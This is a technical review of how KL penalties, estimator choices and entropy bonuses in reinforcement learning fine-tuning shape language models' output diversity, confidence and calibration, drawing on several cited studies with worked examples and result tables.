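*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi_\star$ is the posterior. In the hedging example, the prior odds of assertion are 2 to 3. The reward multiplies them by 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the reward counts as very strong evidence when $\beta$ is small.

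Korbak and colleagues argue that if one text has the highest reward, the best policy under RL without a KL penalty produces only that text, even if the reward is perfect and the model has explored every alternative. They cite studies of translation, summarization and dialogue in which models lost fluency and variety in this way. They add that people can measure a model's uncertainty if it has a full distribution over outputs, which makes it safer to use where mistakes have serious consequences.

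The Bayesian reading does not guarantee calibration, however. The evidence in this update is a text's high reward, which may have nothing to do with whether the text is true. If the reward favours confident wording, the posterior is more confident than the prior even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set KL distance. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL distance but not the true reward.

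### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty keeps a policy from narrowing to a few answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it does. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, multiplying those probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ never produces a zero, so the optimal policy gives every answer some probability too.

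Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, support this with a small experiment. They taught a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 points, then trained it with RL that rewarded valid paths. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but kept losing variety until it produced only one path for each pair of endpoints. With the penalty, it still found many paths, but its training accuracy was lower. Stronger penalties preserved more variety and lowered accuracy further. They conclude that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is already capable, but holds back learning when the base model is weak.

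GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They compare any two answers:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_\star(y_1)}{\pi_\star(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the higher-reward answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The lower-reward answer keeps a nonzero probability, but one so small that the model will never give that answer in practice. The formula also gives the $\beta$ at which the preference between two answers flips. In the hedging example this is $0.5/\ln 1.5 \approx 1.23$, and at any smaller value the policy asserts more often than it hedges.

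If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the trained model keeps the reference model's odds at every $\beta$, as it did for Sydney and Melbourne. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure when both answers are correct, because RL never makes the rarer one more common relative to the other.

A KL penalty can preserve a model's hedging even when training removes the uncertainty from its answer probabilities. Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and hedges 60% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A program gives every right answer a reward of 1, hedged or not. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches one that always answers this question correctly but still hedges 60% of the time. This follows from the formula only if the network can change its answers without changing its style, which real training may not allow.

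The formula also does not fully explain the observed collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds, so the optimum alone explains a complete collapse only if those odds were already extreme.

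Dymetman suggests an explanation. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy approaches the base model's distribution restricted to right answers as $\beta$ falls. A real network usually can't represent this distribution exactly, so training has to produce an imperfect policy. Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, three of them valid, and the ideal probabilities for the valid ones are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect policy keeps these proportions but produces an invalid output 7% of the time. Another is invalid only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Under the objective above, the second policy is better whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, although it has lost most of the variety. A small $\beta$ can therefore favour collapse even though its ideal target is diverse. Dymetman illustrates this mechanism on toy problems, so it is an open question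 how much of the collapse in large models it explains.

Other work changes the reward instead of relying on the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term and argues that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. GX-Chen and colleagues instead add reward to good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, so that the optimum gives all good answers equal probability. This restores variety but discards the reference model's relative probabilities for those answers, so it doesn't necessarily improve calibration.

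### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". This suggests that replacing the usual penalty with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ would preserve more of the reference model's uncertainty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the intuition doesn't carry over directly, because the descriptions apply to fitting a restricted model to a fixed target, and here changing the penalty changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

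$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's odds unchanged, and a small $\beta$ again concentrates probability on the highest reward. But the two directions differ in how quickly this happens. In the hedging example, the optimal share of hedges is:

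| $\beta$ | Penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 1.2% |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the share of hedges shrinks in proportion to $\beta$ with forward KL, but exponentially with reverse KL, the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that forward KL can't make up for a weak penalty, but at the same small $\beta$ it preserves more hedging than reverse KL. Both penalties preserve hedges whether or not they are warranted.

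Experiments give a less consistent picture. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They tested it on Bird, which matches the training data; Spider, a different set of databases; and six sets of math problems. The table gives the percentage of questions the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. For math, it gives the average with 8 to 64 attempts.

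| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

Forward and reverse KL performed about the same on the training task. On math, which was not part of the training, forward KL kept the starting model's performance, while reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

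However, these runs differed in more than the direction of the KL penalty. In the forward-KL version, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to prompts that the starting model had solved in at least six of eight attempts, and computed it from correct answers that this model had written before training. The penalty in effect trained the model to keep producing its own correct answers, which may explain much of the benefit.

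These figures also roughly indicate how the model's uncertainty changed. On Bird, the starting model found a right answer within 16 attempts for about 57% of the questions it first got wrong. After GRPO without a penalty, the figure was 22%, and with either penalty it was just under 30%. These percentages assume that the model also solved within 16 attempts every question it got right at first. When a trained model is wrong, it is therefore less likely than the starting model to produce the right answer when asked again. If its wrong answers also agree with one another, repeated sampling would make it look confident, but Li and colleagues did not report whether they do.

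Other comparisons point in different directions:

- *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.
- *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL much better, but its penalty used a distribution built from the current policy, so it protected exploration, not the original model's knowledge.
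- GX-Chen and colleagues compared the directions on creative questions with their modified reward. Forward KL gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer and reverse KL gave 4.1, with standard errors of about 0.25.

KL divergence can also serve as the main objective. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for matching a known distribution of answers, and derives a separate reward for each direction of KL. This targets calibration directly, but it requires knowing the right probabilities in advance.

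### What the code actually penalizes

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the policy samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of estimating it don't compute the gradient of the intended penalty.

Let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The two usual estimators are

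$$k_1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$$

If assertion and hedging are the only two tokens, and the policy now asserts 90% of the time while the reference model asserts 40%, then $k_1$ is 0.81 and $k_3$ is 0.26 for an assertion. For a hedge, they are −1.79 and 3.21. Both estimators average 0.55, which is the true KL divergence.

But training uses the gradient, which has two parts because changing the weights changes both the estimate for each sample and how often the policy draws that sample. A program that adds the estimate to the loss computes only the first part, and one that subtracts it from the reward computes only the second. For $k_1$, the first part averages to zero, so the reward version gives the full gradient and the loss version contributes nothing on average. For $k_3$, neither version gives the correct gradient.

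The table shows how strongly each version pulls the 90% policy back toward hedging. We measure this pull as the slope of the penalty with respect to the logit of asserting, calculated from these formulas. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training language models.

| Version | Pull toward hedging | What it amounts to | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.23 | The intended reverse KL penalty | Stable |
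| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 on average | No penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.27 | A push away from the reference model | Partial or total collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.50 | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

The third row has the wrong sign because the $k_3$ penalty is 3.21 for a hedge and only 0.26 for an assertion, so the policy learns to hedge even less, although it already hedges less than the reference model.

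The last row describes GRPO's usual penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum in the hedging example would keep 1% of hedges under the intended reverse KL penalty, but 11% under this code. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had already proved that the gradient is wrong and identified popular open-source projects that might be affected. In their small test problem, a policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss converged to the optimum of the forward KL penalty, which they call "reverse". For longer texts, the code only partly matches a forward KL penalty, because it compares the two models on text from the policy instead of the reference model. The code also ignores how each token affects later ones.

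Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. The correct version, $k_1$ in the reward, beat $k_3$ in the loss on every test. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher on math and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. Qwen also had lower entropy with the correct version, as the difference between the two optima would suggest. Correcting the code may therefore make a model more accurate and more certain, but the entropy figures don't show whether the extra certainty was justified.

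When the training data comes from a slightly older policy, as it often does in large training runs, none of the four versions gives the correct gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study how to reweight the samples to correct for this. A published $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward scale, the estimator, where the code applies it and the age of the samples.

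### From adaptive penalties to none

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes how the use of $\beta$ has changed. The first project to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, did not fix its value. The developers chose a target KL distance, and a controller adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

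If the policy's distance from the reference model was 10% above the target, $\beta$ rose by 1%. The limits on $e_t$ kept each change to at most 2%. Adjusting $\beta$ this way made runs comparable, because they all ended up at about the same distance from the reference model.

A limit on total KL does not specifically protect hedges. In the hedging example, a policy that never hedges has a reverse KL of only 0.92, however large the reward for asserting. If the limit for a whole answer were 10, dropping the hedge would use less than a tenth of it.

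Developers later moved to small fixed values. Open Instruct, an open-source training library, uses 0.05 and applies the penalty in the loss. Many RLVR projects have since dropped the penalty. Lambert names GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, as recent examples. In TMax, a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and its developers chose $\beta = 0$.

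One reason for the change is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. Another is that agents now work through long sequences of steps, where instability comes mainly from the gap between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained. Newer methods limit that gap instead of the distance from the original model. Even without a penalty, the implicit regularization that Lambert describes tends to keep the policy close to the original model.

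Developers have mostly judged these choices by reward and accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose. Li and colleagues found that, with reverse KL, the model learned less well at $\beta$ values above 0.02 than with DAPO, a GRPO variant with no KL penalty. The sweeps by Wang and colleagues and by GX-Chen and colleagues also measured variety, but none of the four studies compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. Researchers could extend Shah and colleagues' setup to do this, using the correct gradient and a fixed reward scale. They could sample repeated answers at each $\beta$ and report ECE and AUROC alongside accuracy, with the reference model's scores as the baseline.

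## Does an entropy bonus keep a reasoning model from becoming overconfident?

Many RLVR projects have dropped the KL penalty, and some add an entropy bonus. The bonus rewards a policy for staying uncertain about its next token, so it might prevent overconfidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that it could substitute for a calibration objective, but doesn't test the idea. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It varies the strength of the bonus and compares the probabilities that the trained models give to right and wrong responses.

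### A reward for spread

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, give the usual form of the objective. With $\alpha$ for the coefficient, it is

$$J = J_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|o|} H_j$$

where $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary RL objective, $o$ is the response to question $q$, and $H_j$ is the entropy of the distribution from which the model draws token $j$.

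Because the bonus amounts to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, the KL optimum from the previous section becomes, for a single choice,

$$\pi_\star(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')/\alpha}}$$

This formula contains no reference model, so the optimum depends only on the rewards, not on the original model's probabilities. If the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney and Melbourne, then at $\alpha = 1$ the optimal probabilities are 0.58 for Canberra and 0.21 for each of the other two, even though the original model gave Sydney 2.7 times the probability of Melbourne.

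### Why entropy collapses without it

RLVR often makes a model's output distributions much narrower, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. In one run by Jin and colleagues, the average entropy per token of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 0.37 to 0.018.

Confidence rises as entropy falls. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve just because accuracy does, so they also calculated a version using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This overconfidence error grew from 0.312 to 0.362. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose token probabilities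 approached 1 in both correct and incorrect solutions.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the reward. If $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of right solutions to a question, the expected accuracy is

$$J_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+}\pi(y)$$

They state that, without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts all its probability on one right solution. This is too strong, because a policy that splits its probability between two right solutions also scores 1. Their argument does show that an optimal policy *may* put all its probability on one solution, since dropping the others doesn't lower the reward. A small entropy bonus breaks the tie in favour of an even split.

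All these policies always answer that question correctly, so their certainty does no harm there. Overconfidence appears on other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so extreme probabilities carry over to similar questions, even though the right answer can change abruptly.

The reward alone doesn't explain why training ends at a narrow optimum instead of a broad one. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived an approximation for how one update changes the entropy at a given position. Suppose that a token has probability $\pi$ and advantage $A$, meaning its response's reward relative to the group's average. The change in entropy then has the same sign as

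$$-A\,(\ln \pi + H)$$

In the Canberra example, $H$ is 0.83. For Canberra, $-\ln\pi$ is 0.41, below $H$, so rewarding Canberra lowers the entropy. For Sydney, it is 1.41, above $H$, so rewarding Sydney raises the entropy. Penalizing either city has the opposite effect. The policy samples Canberra two times in three, so if both answers were equally good, most rewards would go to Canberra, which was already likelier.

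Jin and colleagues tested this account by training one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. The first model's final entropy was 0.015, and the second's was 0.88.

### Varying the coefficient

For their main comparison, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, without a KL penalty. They set the entropy coefficient to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002; the negative value penalizes entropy. They calculated the average log probability per token of each model's right and wrong responses.

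Before RL, the model generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO without a bonus raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The results changed steadily with the coefficient:

| Coefficient | Entropy during training | Overconfidence and loss of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | Collapsed further than without a bonus | Worst |
| 0 | Collapsed | Second worst |
| 0.001 | Collapsed less | Milder |
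| 0.002 | Kept rising late in training | Mildest |

This is good evidence that the bonus limits token confidence, because only the coefficient changed. The evidence that it helps a model distinguish right answers from wrong ones is weaker. Log probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the gap between right and wrong responses tends to shrink whenever both approach zero. If right responses average −0.02 per token and wrong ones −0.04, multiplying every log probability by five would widen the gap from 0.02 to 0.10. But every response would keep its rank, so AUROC would not change.

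Jin and colleagues judged calibration from these distributions and did not report ECE or AUROC. The average probability of a response's tokens also does not estimate the chance that its answer is right. The researchers did not measure what the models wrote about their own confidence, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus made any response more cautious.

A further experiment repeated part of the study with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but without varying the coefficient. GRPO again raised the probabilities of right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left a wider gap than ordinary GRPO, while training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages left a narrower one. This supports the link between entropy and this gap in a second model family. Training on zero or negative advantages also gave lower average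 accuracy on the math benchmarks, 17.1% compared with 21.4% for ordinary GRPO.

### Other settings that change entropy

Developers can change a model's entropy without a bonus. Jin and colleagues varied the clipping thresholds and the number of updates per batch. GRPO programs often sample one large batch of responses and update the model several times on parts of it. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a slightly outdated policy, so researchers call the later updates *off-policy*.

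The table shows each model's final entropy, its average accuracy on five math benchmarks, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the runs used four updates per batch and clipping thresholds of 0.2 in both directions.

| Setting | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) | Solved in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
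| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Upper threshold 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower threshold 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower threshold 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Final entropy varied more than thirtyfold, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points. A developer who compared only accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

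Hao and colleagues explain why the two thresholds have opposite effects. With an upper threshold of 0.2, training stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because a 20% increase would put its probability above 1. The upper threshold therefore mainly limits rare tokens that led to right answers, and raising it lets them become more likely. The lower threshold mainly protects rare tokens that led to wrong answers, so loosening it lets their probabilities fall toward zero faster.

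Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to clipping, but Jin and colleagues' results suggest that it is not the main cause. With one update per batch, the new and old policies are identical when the update begins, so clipping has no effect, yet entropy still fell from 0.37 to 0.118. Additional updates made entropy fall faster with the standard clipping thresholds and rise faster with a higher upper threshold, so they seem to amplify whatever trend the other settings produce.

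Training on fewer, more similar problems also reduced entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the problems by similarity and trained on only the largest groups. With 616 problems, the final entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set, though accuracy was slightly higher (45.1% versus 44.1%). Training on a random sample of 616 problems gave an entropy of 0.029, so the smaller number of problems seems to have mattered more than their similarity.

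These experiments measured entropy and accuracy, so any effect on calibration is an inference. Clipping made no difference in the gene forecasts that Bereket and Leskovec studied, which is a reason for caution. In a synthetic version of that task, they also found nearly the same calibration with one update per batch as with ten. However, their reward was a proper scoring rule, and clipping and repeated updates could matter more when the model is rewarded only for right answers.

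### When the bonus is too strong

The range of useful coefficients is narrow. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, its entropy had exploded by step 40. The distribution for the first token was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the responses were mostly meaningless. Entropy did not explode with a coefficient of 0.001.

A simplified calculation shows why a fivefold change in the bonus coefficient $\alpha$ can matter so much. Suppose one sensible token competes with 128,000 meaningless ones, and choosing a meaningless one lowers the expected reward by 0.03. If training balances the reward against the bonus separately at each position, each meaningless token becomes $e^{-0.03/\alpha}$ times as likely as the sensible one. Together, the meaningless tokens get practically no probability at $\alpha = 0.001$, but 99.7% at $\alpha = 0.005$.

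Jiang and colleagues also describe a chain reaction in which uncertainty about early tokens leads to more uncertainty about later ones. The calculation suggests another way an entropy explosion could sustain itself, because once a response is unlikely to succeed, another meaningless token barely reduces its chance of success.

The right coefficient also depends on the task. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that the same values affected accuracy and response length differently on easy and difficult data. One remedy is to adjust the coefficient during training, as Jin and colleagues did. Their rule raises it by a fixed step while entropy is below a target and lowers it otherwise, and the bonus applies only below the target. With the target set to the original model's entropy, the final entropy was 0.31 and accuracy was 45.4%, slightly above the 45.0% of standard GRPO, so reasoning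 can improve without entropy collapse.

Another remedy is to apply the bonus selectively. Jiang and colleagues restricted it to the most plausible tokens at the positions with the highest entropy, and penalized entropy for moving above or below its initial level. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to positions where the leading tokens had similar probabilities, and added a penalty that applies only when entropy at those positions falls too low.

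Both methods improved the accuracy of majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer to each question, more than the accuracy of single answers. With Jiang and colleagues' method, majority-vote accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 49.2% for an ordinary entropy bonus, while average accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 44.5%. Wrong answers may have agreed with each other less, which would make agreement a better sign of correctness, but the accuracy figures don't establish this.

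### Uncertain wording and uncertain answers

The bonus rewards uncertainty about tokens, which can differ greatly from uncertainty about the answer. A model that chooses evenly among three phrasings of one answer has an entropy of 1.10 nats over its responses but no doubt about the answer. A model can also be evenly split between two answers while having very little entropy per token. If it is certain of every token in a 1,000-token response except one, where it chooses evenly between two methods that lead to different answers, its average entropy per token is only 0.0007 nats.

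*Semantic entropy* measures the second kind of doubt. It uses the same groups of sampled responses as semantic confidence, but takes the entropy over all the groups instead of the share of responses in the largest one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for semantic-level calibration to the usual reward for right answers.

Entropy can also be used to measure a model's uncertainty, rather than to increase it as a bonus does. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model with rewards for reporting its existing uncertainty accurately, using targets derived from entropy and then calibrated. On trivia questions, ECE fell from 42.0% to 7.2% and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82.

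### From "wait" to "so"

RLVR can also change the words that models use while reasoning. Wu, Huang and colleagues (*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and looked at which words appeared where the model's entropy was high. At step 20, these words were varied and often included "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, more assertive words such as "so" and "let" dominated, and they still did at step 200.

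This happened with a raised upper clipping threshold, when overall entropy was high, so entropy collapse can't explain it. Wu and colleagues attribute the change to exploration becoming uniform and low in quality. They think the raised threshold prevents collapse but lets entropy explode, and the model then varies its text within rigid templates without considering real alternatives.

Wu and colleagues trace the entropy explosion to the way GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. A few successes raise the average, which penalizes the other responses in the group, and these penalized responses accounted for most of the growth in entropy. Wu and colleagues replaced the average with a quantile, so that training reinforces only the rare successes on hard questions and penalizes only the remaining failures on easy ones. This kept entropy stable and improved accuracy.

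The change in words does not clearly show that the model became less cautious. A word can leave the high-entropy list because the model uses it less, or because the model has become more certain about when to use it. Wu and colleagues separately counted words typical of human-like reflection in the model's responses. These became more common between steps 20 and 80, then returned toward their original frequency after step 150, so the model did not clearly end up using them less than it did at the start.

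"Wait" is also an ambiguous sign of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) studied how four reasoning models voiced uncertainty on math problems, and found "wait" in 73% of cases, "maybe" in 33% and "perhaps" in 8%. But *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer as a model reasoned, and compared uses of "wait" before and after a sudden jump in that probability. The word usually introduced a new line of thought before the jump, whereas afterwards the model had generally reached its solution and was only double-checking. A decline in "wait" could therefore mean that a model has less doubt or only that it checks its answers less.

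### Penalizing confident errors

An alternative is to reward each response according to how improbable the model found it. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, define a *perplexity bonus* as the average surprise of a response's $T$ tokens:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\pi(o_t\,|\,o_{<t},q)$$

They add it to the reward $r$, with a cap so that it can't outweigh correctness:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

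Here $\omega$ is a weight that can fall during training, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, with $\omega = \alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$. A wrong response with an average surprise of 0.05 gets −0.95, while a less confident wrong response with a surprise of 0.30 gets −0.70. Right responses with the same surprises get 1.05 and 1.30. Confident errors therefore get the lowest reward and unusual right answers the highest. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the entropy bonus, which is the same at a given position whichever token the model samples, so it can't single out a confident mistake.

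The perplexity bonus is closer to an entropy bonus than this suggests. A token's surprise, averaged over the policy's own samples, is exactly the policy's entropy. For a single token and without the cap, the perplexity bonus therefore gives the same average gradient as an entropy bonus, just as $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient for a KL penalty. Over a whole response, the perplexity bonus also credits early tokens for later uncertainty, which the usual entropy bonus does not.

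The bonus depends on correctness only through its cap, and the cap's effect depends on how wrong answers are scored. If wrong answers score 0, their cap is also 0, so only right answers receive a bonus and confident errors get no extra penalty. If wrong answers score −1, right and wrong answers have the same cap.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without an entropy bonus. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks was 48.2% without the bonus (ordinary GRPO) and 50.6% with a bonus whose weight fell during training. With a constant weight, accuracy was again 48.2% and entropy kept fluctuating. The best schedule kept the weight high at first and then cut it abruptly.

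They also tracked the perplexity of right and wrong responses during training, which is higher when the model is less confident in the tokens it generates. Early in ordinary GRPO, the model was more confident in its right responses than its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training. As in Jin and colleagues' comparison, a wider gap may partly reflect lower confidence overall. The responses came from the training batches, so the result doesn't show whether the model would be more confident in right answers than wrong ones on new questions.

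## Does a change in a model's probabilities reach the words it uses?

Nearly all the experiments on regularizers so far measured token confidence, but users read the model's words. Whether a regularizer affects honesty therefore depends partly on how closely a model's stated confidence follows its probabilities.

### A statement of confidence is also made of tokens

Suppose a model has answered "Canberra" and must then state its confidence as 90%, 70% or 50%, which have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If it always picks the most likely option, it outputs 90%. If it samples, its stated confidence averages 81.5%.

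Suppose a regularizer halves every logit in the model, which lowers the probability it gives to Canberra. Its most likely statement is still "90%", and the average of the sampled statements falls only to 76.4%. If the logits were reversed, so that the model favoured "50%", the same flattening would raise the average from 58.5% to 63.6%. Flattening the distribution can therefore make a cautious model sound more confident.

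Training changes more than the scale of the logits, so it could also alter whatever internal state produces a model's statements of confidence. Experiments are needed to determine how much this stated confidence has in common with the confidence in the model's probabilities.

### Do models act on their internal confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence influences its decision to abstain. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling. In a separate pass, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

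The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its token confidence in the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. When that confidence was about 77%, the model abstained half the time.

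To test causation, the researchers averaged Gemma's internal activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model processed 500 new questions. Without this *steering*, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

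This is strong evidence that the steered activations control abstention, but weaker evidence that the model uses an estimate of whether it is right. "High confidence" here meant that the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option. Since the model picks the most probable option, steering the activations to change that gap should change abstention almost by definition. The earlier finding avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before abstention was an option, but it is only a correlation.

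In a final test, the models were told to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o was too cautious. With the threshold at about 46%, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. DeepSeek followed the instruction much more closely. Whether a model abstains thus depends both on its confidence and on how high that confidence must be before it answers, and training could change either.

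### Two signals that only partly overlap

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the two kinds of confidence directly:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token, raw | ECE, token, after temperature scaling | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
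| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for scaled token confidence. This comparison favours token confidence because only token confidence was corrected in it. Before scaling, token confidence was worse calibrated than stated confidence in three of the four models, and a similar correction cut the error of stated confidence to 0.032 or less. The difference in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is more meaningful because neither correction affects it. Token confidence had the higher AUROC in every model.

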